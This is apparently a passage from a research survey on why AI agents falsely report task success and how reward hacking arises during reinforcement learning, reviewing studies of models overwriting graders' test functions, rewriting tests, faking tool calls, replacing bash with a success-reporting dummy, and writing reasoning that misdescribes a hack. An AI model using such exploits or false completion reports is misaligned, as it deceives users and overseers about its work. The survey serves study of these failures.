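Invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 95 of every 100 written-up jobs succeeded, and a certain error message is ten times as common in failed jobs as in successful ones. The odds of success are 19 to 1 before the message appears and 1.9 to 1 afterwards, a probability of about 66 percent. A base model that matched these frequencies exactly, and had no other evidence, would follow the message with a report of success about two times in three. That proportion would be right for its training text, but if the same model works as an agent and sees the message in a job that has failed, it will still report success about two times in three.

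Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a base model can produce false statements even if its training text contains none. They relate writing valid statements to recognising them. Imagine a test that is half valid statements and half errors, and use the base model as a classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

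error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, meaning how far its probabilities are from how often it is right. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so no classifier can do well on them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

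An agent can check a success claim against its own context. This makes the claim more like another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably.

A closing report also has few possible answers. If the only choices are "done" and "not done", V/E equals 1 and the bound above becomes useless. A separate theorem covers questions with exactly one right answer. When there are two choices, the model's error rate must be at least the lowest error rate that any classifier of this kind, built from the same family of models, could achieve. If the best such classifier misjudged 10 percent of reports, at least 10 percent of the model's own reports would be wrong. The theorem does not determine whether those errors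 would be false claims of success or of failure. A shortage of written-up failures would be one reason for them to lean towards success. Applying the theorem to agents is an extrapolation, because Kalai and colleagues study factual answers and do not measure reports of work.

### Demonstrations that nearly all end in success

Developers usually fine-tune an agent on demonstrations, which are complete records of other agents or people doing tasks. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on software agents, points out that the model is trained to imitate every response in a demonstration, which includes the closing message.

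Many developers keep only the demonstrations that worked. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, the researchers checked each final answer for correctness, screened the records for invalid tool results and API errors, and kept 33,000 demonstrations. *RMSWeb* (2026) describes a similar filter for web agents, which also excludes runs where the agent got stuck repeating an action.

Even if every closing message in such a collection is true, two rules fit the data equally well. A model could learn to announce success when the record shows success, or when it is time to stop. The second rule is simpler because it doesn't require the model to read the record. If the filter also removes runs with tool errors, the model has few examples of how to report an error.

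The filtering is well documented, but its effect on closing messages is inferred. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model only on successes and another on a mixture that included honest failure reports, then compare what the two copies said after failing. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Some developers keep failed demonstrations in their training data. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports fine-tuning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,700 demonstrations of command-line work, some of them unsuccessful. Removing the failures hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, perhaps because the failures covered harder tasks and contained more attempts to recover from errors. This result gives developers a reason to keep failures, but keeping them would not necessarily make a model's reports more honest. If a failed demonstration ends with a claim of success, a model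 trained to imitate it learns to make the false claim.

In the two AppWorld agent designs that Advani set aside, the success message did not depend on the work. Agents using these designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". The agent program is a likelier cause than the models, which date from around 2024, because the same four model families wrote "fail" in 454 of the 2,468 statuses (18 percent) they recorded under the other two designs. The program's instructions or worked examples may, for instance, have shown only the command that reports success. Advani does not identify the reason, and the result is little evidence of what the models would have reported if the program had made both options equally clear.

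### Preference training and confident answers

Developers use preference training to make a model more likely to give answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on human choices and then reinforces the answers it scores highly. Like later reinforcement learning on tasks, RLHF can reinforce a false claim only if the model being trained produces it in a sample. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A different model may have written these pairs, so DPO can make an answer more likely even if the model being trained has never produced it.

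There is good evidence that preference training favours confidence, although the evidence comes from answers to questions, not reports of work. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested tended to score responses higher when they stated high confidence rather than low, even when the responses were otherwise the same. It also found that models trained with RLHF consistently overstated their confidence.

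*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked at wording instead of numerical scores. RLHF models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. But the study's reward model favoured plain statements, giving them an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. Human raters were also biased against doubt, but not towards certainty.

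On this evidence, preference training may suppress uncertain admissions of failure more than flat ones. A penalty on doubt would fall mainly on messages such as "I think the refund may not have gone through", which an agent might write after seeing an ambiguous error. It would have less effect on "The refund failed", which is as plain a statement as "Your refund has been sent".

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies a case closer to that of a grader who believes a false report. RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 percent on one question-answering set-up and 14.3 percent on programming, but barely improved correctness. The human evaluators also accepted mistaken arguments and faulty programs more often than before. This shows that training can make bad work more convincing, but not that it produces claims about work that was never done.

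Kalai and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to how developers score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A guess has some chance of being right, so a model scores higher by always guessing. The same reasoning applies to success claims only if the grader relies on the claim, as a person might when choosing between two summaries. SWE-bench, one of the nine, runs tests on the agent's code, so a false report of a fix gets no credit.

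### What released checkpoints show

Some developers of open models release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Researchers could use these checkpoints to measure how often the model falsely claims success after each stage, but no one appears to have done so. The measurement is difficult because a base model can rarely carry out a long agent task. Researchers could instead give every checkpoint the same record of a failed attempt and compare the probabilities it assigns to a false success claim and an honest failure report as the next message.

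The closest available series concerns factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 22,267 of them. It counted an answer as confident if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 95 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong | Confident and correct | Wrong share of confident answers |
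|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13.5% |

Confident errors became nearly 14 times as common from the first checkpoint to the last. Much of that increase happened because the model became more confident in general, including when it was right. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a factor of 3.3, and it had already doubled after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards added the smallest part. The tendency was therefore well established before reinforcement learning began, at least for factual errors.

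A second series, built on Mistral-7B, showed a different pattern. Confident errors fell from 0.84 percent in the base model to 0.06 percent after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 2.99 percent after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the dip to longer answers. The fine-tuned model replied in full sentences, which can be phrased in many ways, and this lowers the average token probability even when the model is sure of the name or date. With a threshold of 80 percent instead of 95, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the measure depends heavily on phrasing, which would be a serious drawback for anyone applying it to closing messages.

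Another experiment by Huang and colleagues bears on whether a model learns confidence as part of a format. They gave fine-tuned models the same questions with and without the usual chat formatting. LLaMA-3-8B made 637 confident errors with the formatting and 108 without it, compared with 18 for the base model. Removing the formatting therefore eliminated 85 percent of the increase over the base model. It eliminated 66 percent for Qwen3-8B and 49 percent for Mistral-7B. They conclude that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the overconfidence. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because the same parameters produced far more confident errors when the text looked like an assistant's turn. This is some indirect evidence that fine-tuning teaches models a confident ending as part of the format of a reply.

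Studies of calibration have found that post-training makes token probabilities less reliable. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that every post-training stage of Olmo 2, another open model, was less well calibrated on trivia questions than its base model. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But a model's token probabilities may not match the confidence it expresses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words.

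Measures of how candidly a model explains itself do not show a consistent trend either. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 on questions containing a planted hint, and recorded how often a model followed the hint without admitting it. Concealment was lowest after supervised fine-tuning and rose after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down. Yet *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that during post-training, the explanations of models in the same family became more useful for predicting their behaviour. Because these related traits move in different directions, we cannot infer from them how false completion claims change from stage to stage.

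### Why a false sentence is easier to find than an exploit

An agent that usually issues refunds already writes "your refund has been sent" in most of its rollouts, so it can write the same short sentence after a failure without discovering anything new. Smyth and colleagues observe that harder tasks take more effort to do, while claiming to have done them still takes little.

To exploit a flaw in a test, an agent might have to find the test file, work out how the grader uses it, write code that satisfies only those tests, and submit that code in place of a real attempt. If each of these four unusual steps had a one-in-20 chance, the whole sequence would occur once in 160,000 rollouts, or about once in 10,000 groups of 16. By contrast, if the agent makes a false claim in 45 percent of its failures, only about one in 14,000 groups of 16 failed rollouts would contain no false claim. Starting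 rates vary widely among exploits because some are much shorter and more familiar than this one.

The contrast also weakens as graders check more. When a grader reads the tool log, a bare claim of success is no longer enough, and the agent may have to forge evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their records experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. A model is much less likely to produce such a forgery by chance than a bare claim.

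The older models in AppWorld provide the best available hint of the early rate of ordinary false claims. Among failures in which the agent chose a status, the share marked "success" ranged from 67 percent for LLaMA-3 to 89 percent for DeepSeekCoder. When these models were built, developers did much less reinforcement learning on long agent tasks than they do now, so a high rate probably doesn't require that training. The models had still been through other post-training, and we can't separate its effects from those of pretraining using these figures.

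The AppWorld failures also suggest that agents make false success claims even when a task isn't too hard. Advani found that agents falsely claimed success in 88 percent of failures at the lowest difficulty level and 70 percent at the highest. On the easy tasks, agents that made false claims had used 23 API calls on average, compared with 37 for those that reported failure. This looks more like stopping early and reporting success as usual than covering up a long, unsuccessful effort.

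A behaviour must occur before its own reward can reinforce it, and false success claims often occur from the start of training. This is inferred from how easy such a claim is to produce and from the older models' behaviour, since no one has published the starting rates directly. Where it holds, the first false claim comes with little or no delay on tasks the model fails. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem in training models to state their confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence levels the model already expresses, so a model that almost always gives the same level has little to learn from. The researchers therefore use supervised fine-tuning to change the range of levels before reinforcement learning begins.

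## Experiments on whether models find the misbehaviour unaided

The most relevant experiments study models that exploit coding tests. In each, a model can reward-hack an automatic grader without saying anything false about its work. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on false success claims. The coding results are still relevant because a rare exploit, like a rare false claim, must occur in a rollout before its own reward can reinforce it.

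A model finds a hack unaided if it discovers the hack without having seen it described or demonstrated in the prompt, in documents or in fine-tuning examples. Some models have done this within a hundred updates, while others have failed to find a hack even with help.

### A hack that starts at about one in a thousand

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment in which Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, can overwrite the tests that grade it. Each prompt contains a programming problem and the name of the function the grader will call, run_tests(). If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the environment runs the model's version instead of the real tests. The prompt doesn't mention this. A successful hack earns the same reward as a correct solution.

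Before training, Qwen 3 4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, using 16 rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 256. The batch size must count rollouts, not prompts, because the researchers equate 20 percent of rollouts with about 50 out of 256. Each step therefore used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. At the pre-training rate, the expected number of hacks or attempts is 0.0009 × 256, or about 0.23 per step.

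The model began to hack regularly after 80 to 100 steps. At the starting rate, there would be a 90 percent chance of at least one hack or attempt in the first ten steps, and about 18 hacks or attempts in the first 80. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from the slow growth of a rare behaviour rather than the wait for it to first appear. After 200 steps, the model hacked in about 79 percent of its responses to new problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so the reward for hacking caused the rise.

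The starting rate of 0.09 percent is uncertain. The evaluation set contained 113 problems, and the researchers sampled ten responses to each. If they measured the rate on this set, 0.09 percent is a single response out of 1,130, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.5 percent. That range is equivalent to anything from one hack every 170 steps to more than one per step. The outcome also depended on the prompt. In a single run where the prompt explained more fully how run_tests() should behave, the final hacking rate was only about 21 percent.

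Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the same loophole on a much larger scale, using 325 runs of Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. Policies that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The starting rate is therefore not the only influence on timing, although Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) as evidence that it helps predict when onset occurs.

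Onset also came earlier when the model made more attempts at each prompt. Deng and colleagues suggest that extra rollouts make a rare hack more likely to appear. However, their 19.3 million rollouts over 75,000 steps average about 257 per step, which suggests that they kept the batch near 256 and used fewer prompts when they increased the group size. In that case, a step would contain no more hacks than before. The earlier onset could instead come from the weight GRPO gives to a lone success, which rises from 3.9 in a group of 16 to 7.9 in a group of 64.

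A second loophole in the same study shows that a behaviour can come to dominate even if it starts out rarer than another that earns the same reward. The prompt included a few example tests, and a program that passed only those still earned full reward. At first, many of the programs that did so were ordinary failed attempts, and far fewer plainly hard-coded the expected answers. Hard-coding nevertheless came to dominate, whereas in the simple model of Rad and colleagues the most common of several equally rewarded behaviours wins. Perhaps hard-coding spread because it works on almost any problem, so reinforcing it on one prompt also helps on others, while a bug that happens to pass one problem's examples is useless on the next. A false success claim has the same advantage, since the same sentence can work on every task where the grader accepts it.

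### Runs in which hacking barely grew

Larger models from the same family learned little or no hacking unaided in a different set of environments. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. The problem descriptions contain disguised clues, such as log entries and error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 8B and 14B. It tried giving the models feedback after a first attempt, changing the mix of exploits and adjusting the training settings, but hacking still grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt included an instruction to look for exploits.

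In one example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates how fast hacking grew, because the measure also counted honest attempts that produced faulty programs but were accepted by a weak grader.

One explanation is that the models seldom tried the exploits, but EleutherAI gives no starting rates for these runs to confirm this. If the 26 exploit types were spread evenly, each would work on about 29 problems, whereas overwriting run_tests() worked on all 992 training problems in the Qwen 3 4B study. A model that found one of EleutherAI's exploits would therefore also have had far fewer chances to earn reward with it again.

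A fine-tuning experiment by EleutherAI helps separate the ability to hack from the tendency to do it. EleutherAI trained several models on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35 percent of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited the grader in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent.

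If a model finds an exploit only when asked to look for one, the exploit won't appear in training rollouts whose prompts don't include that request. Tests of what a model can do may therefore greatly overstate how often it uses exploits at the start of training. EleutherAI later looked for ways to sample exploits while their probability is still low.

### Telling the model about the hack

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic also found it very hard to get its Claude models to find reward hacks through exploration without help. Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) therefore supplied knowledge of the hacks in one of two ways. The main question was whether a model that learns to hack also becomes misaligned in other ways, so the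 researchers needed a model that hacked but didn't particularly need to know whether it would have started on its own.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the Anthropic method they set out to reproduce. Anthropic trained the model on coding environments from its production training that were open to three hacks. The model could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed failed tests to passes in the test report. It learned about these hacks from the prompt in one version of the experiment and from earlier synthetic document fine-tuning in the other.

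In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers use a language model to write thousands of documents that resemble pretraining text, such as invented news articles, research papers and blog posts. Each mentions the information they want to implant. They then train the target model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe the behaviour but don't show the target model doing it, and the prompts used in later training don't have to mention it.

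*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that portray reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved model. It then trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A correct program would fail these tests, so hacks would face much less competition from honest solutions.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeated Anthropic's experiment with two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the full training process, and two sizes of GPT-OSS. They used the same three hacks, on competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Harder problems made hacking more consistent, as one would expect if honest solutions compete with hacks for reward.

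In the first setting, the system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most of the KL penalties tested. In the second setting, Golechha and colleagues removed these hints and fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either. A configuration mistake produced a third setting with both the documents and the hints, in which all four models learned to hack.

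Golechha and colleagues also tested the models after the document training but before reinforcement learning. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned one of the three hacks in 25 to 30 percent of answers, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. When the prompt did not describe the hacks, the original models never hacked the coding problems, while the document-trained models did so at a very low rate. The Olmo results fit the argument, since the documents seem to have led those models to hack occasionally and reinforcement learning then made hacking common. The GPT-OSS models had learned the same information but did not show the same result.

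The document runs needed larger groups and looser clipping than the runs with hints. The clipping limit is relative, so a limit of 20 percent would let a token with a probability of 50 percent rise to about 60 percent, but one at 0.1 percent only to about 0.12 percent. Loosening the upper limit therefore helps rare outputs most, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The need for both changes suggests that the hacks were hard to reinforce because they were rare. It does not show this, because the researchers made the changes to get hacking started and did not compare the settings one at a time.

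All three settings gave the model documents, hints, or both. The Olmo models might have found the hacks without the documents, so their success does not show that the documents were necessary. The models' training also differed, since Olmo received its documents before any instruction training, whereas OpenAI had already fully trained GPT-OSS.

In a smaller but cleaner comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six endings to the system prompt, which ranged from requests to hack to instructions not to. The model learned to hack in every case, soonest when it was asked to. The wording probably affected the timing, since nothing else differed, but each version was run only once. Because the wording stayed in place throughout training, it could have affected every later rollout as well as the starting rate of hacking.

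### Finding hacks without a description

Yudelson and Ivanov dropped the documents, the hints and the KL penalty. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a mixture of existing coding tasks and their own environments, which required many different exploits. Both models learned to hack and found their first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before hacking.

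Some of GPT-OSS's hacks were surprisingly elaborate. One environment ran its tests in several ways so that no single exploit would work on all of them. GPT-OSS got around this by replacing bash, the program that runs the computer's commands, with a dummy that always reports success. Kimi more often hard-coded the expected outputs.

GPT-OSS 120B had failed to learn hacking in both of UK AISI's document runs, but this result shows that it could find a hack without reading about one. The environments probably account for much of the difference, because they offered a wider variety of exploits, some of which were easier to find. Yudelson and Ivanov also used a curriculum to encourage exploration, and changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some faster than others.

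A curriculum can help a model find hacks without anyone describing them. If a model starts in an environment where exploits are easy to find, training there may make it more inclined to look for them elsewhere. On harder tasks, it could then sample hacks that its starting policy would almost never have tried. This is compatible with the argument, but it makes "unaided" a matter of degree, because the researchers arranged the tasks to make discovery more likely, even though nobody told these models about the hacks.

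In SWE-Fixer, one of the existing environments, GPT-OSS learned to change the test settings so that every test was skipped, but Kimi never found a hack. Kimi had a lower initial tendency to hack, which fits the argument. But Yudelson and Ivanov also had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, and they suggest that this might explain its failure to find one. They do not give numerical starting rates of hacking for either model.

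### Changing only the starting policy

A causal test would change how often the starting policy hacks, then apply the same training to each version. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The model must combine a set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It receives one file containing the puzzle and another containing the test, and can edit both. It can solve the puzzle honestly by writing a valid expression, or hack it by changing the target to one it can reach or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

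Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned models on the puzzles by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the puzzles, although the same loophole was open to them.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 demonstrations by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every demonstration that passed the test, including roughly 190 hacks (about 1.2 percent), in which o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had not learned to hack before, ended up hacking in 96 percent of its responses.

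Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the hacks in the demonstrations were responsible by removing them, roughly one demonstration in 80, and repeating the same training. Qwen 2.5 7B's hacking rate then stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than in any other version of the experiment. This is strong evidence that what a model learns before reinforcement learning can determine whether it learns to hack during training.

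Another experiment varied the share of hacks among 2,000 demonstrations. All three small models tested started hacking later when the share was 5 percent than when it was 10 or 20 percent. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only the timing, and every version eventually hacked about 80 percent of the time. But Qwen 2.5 3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the lowest share and at roughly 45 to 52 percent with the higher ones.

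The proportion of hacks seems to matter more than their number. The 5 percent set contained 100 hacks, compared with roughly 190 in the original set, yet it produced far more hacking in Llama 3.2 3B. That model's hacking rate had stayed below 20 percent after training on the original set. The two experiments differed in the total amount of fine-tuning, so the comparison is not exact.

The demonstrations may also have determined the kind of hack. Qwen 2.5 7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen 2.5 3B, which had seen no demonstrations, always changed the target. These are different models, so the demonstrations may not be the only reason for the difference.

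Seeding does not always lead to hacking. Llama 3.1 8B was given the same contaminated demonstrations, but its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may be responsible. EleutherAI likewise reported that Llama models were much less able to find exploits, even when told to look for them.

The table compares the main experiments by how well they isolate the effect of the starting policy.

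| Comparison | Effect on hacking | What limits the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues: hacks kept in or removed from the demonstrations | 96 percent or near zero | Fine-tuning may change more than the starting rate |
| Khalifa and colleagues: 5, 10 or 20 percent hacks | Latest onset at 5 percent | The same, and only small models |
| Golechha and colleagues: different endings to the prompt | Earliest when the prompt asked for hacks | The wording stayed in place during training |
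| EleutherAI: told to look for exploits or not | Very slow growth unless told | The instruction stayed in place during training |
| Yudelson and Ivanov: GPT-OSS or Kimi | Kimi never hacked SWE-Fixer | Different models and quality of training |
| Qwen 3 4B: loophole open or closed | 79 percent or near zero | Tests the reward, not the starting rate |

Only the two comparisons by Khalifa and colleagues change the starting policy while keeping the later training the same. The prompt comparisons are also causal, but they show the effect of an instruction that is always present. The contrast between GPT-OSS and Kimi is only a correlation.

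Even the best comparison does not prove that the starting rate is the whole mechanism, because fine-tuning on hacks might also make a model quicker to apply a successful hack to new puzzles. The experiment cannot separate this effect from a higher chance of trying a hack at all. The models that later hacked almost constantly showed almost no hacking when reinforcement learning began, so a low rate measured at the start does not rule out frequent hacking later.

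### Hacking behind a description of honest work

In the UK AISI reproduction, Olmo 7B hacked at similar rates with and without a KL penalty when the prompt described the hacks. But Golechha and colleagues noticed that, with the penalty, the model was much more likely to write reasoning before its code as if it were solving the problem honestly, and then submit a hack. This reasoning gave a false account of the work, even though the system prompt had told the model to keep its reasoning faithful to its output.

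In later tests, the same UK AISI team trained Olmo 32B three times with the penalty and three times without it. The reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. The team trained Qwen 2.5 32B only once each way, and about 70 percent of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, compared with nearly 100 percent with it.

UK AISI thinks the KL penalty suppresses reasoning about the hack. The problems are so hard that hacking is almost the only way to earn the main reward, so training makes the hacks common. But the three hacks are simple, and a model can learn to write them without first reasoning about them. Once it can, the content of its reasoning no longer affects the main reward. The KL penalty still applies to every token, including the reasoning. It therefore penalises reasoning about how to cheat, which is unlike what the starting policy would have written, but not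 reasoning about an honest solution.

The KL formula given earlier supports this explanation if the starting policy is equally likely to write a hack after honest reasoning and after reasoning about the hack. The best policy then changes only the code and leaves the distribution of reasoning unchanged. If reasoning about the hack makes the hack more likely, some of that reasoning should remain.

Applying the KL penalty only to the code, and not to the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, so the penalty on the reasoning is an important part of the explanation but not all of it. Passing the tests earned a reward of 4, and subtracting 0.5 when the reasoning was unfaithful made it almost completely faithful. UK AISI calls the investigation preliminary. It used only three hacks, all easy to memorise, and the team doesn't know whether leading developers use KL penalties in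 training.

This result is the closest of the coding exploits to a fabricated success claim, because the model describes work that its own output contradicts. However, the description comes before the code, is not addressed to a user, and earns no reward itself. The starting policy already wrote such reasoning when it was trying to solve problems honestly. Training changed what the model did next, while the penalty kept the description mostly the same.

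Final reports could become false in the same way, although no one seems to have tested this. Suppose a coding agent normally fixes a bug and then reports the fix. If training taught it to bypass the tests instead, a KL penalty would still favour its usual closing message. That message would now be false, even though no grader had scored it above an honest one.

### What carries over to false reports

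Of these findings, the difficulty of finding a hack probably applies least to false success claims, because agents already make such claims in many of their failures. The runs in which models were slow to find a hack are a better guide to cases where the agent has to forge evidence to convince the grader.

Learning to exploit code does not necessarily lead a model to exploit other kinds of task. The models Yudelson and Ivanov trained hacked much more often on software tasks than on others, although they did get somewhat better at hacking the others. Wong and colleagues also found reward hacking outside code when they trained Qwen 3 4B in a medical chat environment, which it could exploit through sycophancy, and in one where it wrote biographies. Flattering a patient is closer to making a false report than rewriting a test is, because flattery and false reports both earn reward through what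 the model says.

The lesson about contaminated demonstrations probably carries over best to false success claims. Khalifa and colleagues let hacks into their data by trusting a test that the model could rewrite. A developer who selected demonstrations by their closing messages would let in false success claims in the same way. The tau2-bench attempts that Advani studied included 8,146 genuine successes and 616 false ones. If every genuine success ended with a clear success message, keeping all attempts with such a message would produce a set in which 7 percent of the demonstrations were false. A smaller share of hacks, 1.2 percent, was enough to make Qwen 2.5 7B hack habitually, though false claims may not spread from demonstrations as readily as hacks do. Checking the database before keeping a demonstration would remove the false claims.

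## Sampling temperature and other settings that decide what gets tried

The developer's settings, as well as the model, affect how often a false success claim appears in the rollouts and how quickly its probability can grow. The worked examples so far took the claim's probability as given, which amounts to sampling every token at a temperature of 1. Developers often train at other temperatures. They also choose a group size and clipping limits, and some add a bonus for varied output.

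### What temperature does to a rare choice

A sampler with temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, give a formula equivalent to

π_τ(v) = π(v)^(1/τ) / Σ π(w)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. With only two options, this divides the log-odds by τ.

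Suppose a single token decides whether the refund agent reports the failure or claims success, and the false claim has a probability of 0.001 at a temperature of 1. That probability falls to about 0.00001 at a temperature of 0.6 and rises to about 0.003 at 1.2. With groups of 16 samples, the first false claim would take an average of about 6,200 groups at 0.6, 63 at 1 and 20 at 1.2.

Temperature also changes how long the claim takes to dominate. In the plain-gradient model, if the update still uses the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, the claim takes about 390 units of time to reach one half with sampling at 1.2, 1,013 at 1, and about 60,000 at 0.6.

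Because temperature acts on each token separately, behaviours with the same overall probability can respond differently to it. The table assumes that every choice has two options and that the choices are independent.

| What the false claim requires | Rate at 0.6 | Rate at 1 | Rate at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice of 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| Three choices of 10% | 0.000016 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |
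| Ten choices of 50% | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| One choice of 60% | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Two equally likely tokens stay equally likely at any temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't affect a claim that is rare because ten even choices must all go one way. It has the most effect on a claim that depends on one very unlikely word. A developer can't tell from the overall rate alone which of these applies.

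A higher temperature can make a behaviour rarer if the behaviour depends on many token choices. Suppose forging a tool log takes one choice with a probability of 0.001, followed by 200 tokens that the agent gets right 99 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the forgery succeeds in about 0.013 percent of rollouts. At 1.2, the first choice is about three times as likely, but each later token goes wrong about twice as often, so the overall rate drops to about 0.004 percent. A bare false claim has few tokens to get wrong, so raising the temperature would favour it over forged evidence.

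*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) measured how likely Qwen 2.5 7B was to start its answers to maths problems with different tokens. The most likely first token had an average probability of 65 percent, while the twentieth most likely had 0.0013 percent. Raising the temperature to 2 brought the twentieth up to about 0.18 percent, which still gave it only a 1.4 percent chance of appearing in a group of eight answers. Its rarity had little to do with accuracy, since the model solved 85 percent of the problems when forced to start with that token, compared with 88 percent when it started with the most likely one.

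Kim and No's remedy is to draw the first token uniformly from the 20 most likely. This gives the twentieth token a 5 percent chance, nearly 4,000 times its usual probability, before any training has changed the model. If an agent's false claims depended on a rare opening word, the same sampling method could make them appear regularly in rollouts from the first training step.

### When the false claim is already the likelier ending

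Lowering the temperature makes the likelier of two options even more likely, so a common false claim becomes more common. If the agent falsely claims success after 60 percent of its failures, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 raises this to about 66 percent. At a temperature of zero, known as greedy decoding, the sampler always takes the likeliest token, and the agent would make the false claim every time. A developer who lowers the temperature to suppress rare false claims would therefore also make common ones more frequent.

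Khalifa and colleagues measured a similar effect for cheating on tests. Their trained Qwen 2.5 7B model hacked in 85.0 percent of responses at a temperature of 1 and 96.3 percent at zero, but the rates for Qwen 2.5 3B were almost the same, at 60.0 and 60.7 percent. They suggest this is because the smaller model's outputs were more varied, but variation would normally make a model more sensitive to temperature. A more likely explanation is that the smaller model almost always hacked some puzzles and almost never hacked others. An average rate of false claims could hide the same split between tasks, and changing the temperature would then barely affect that average.

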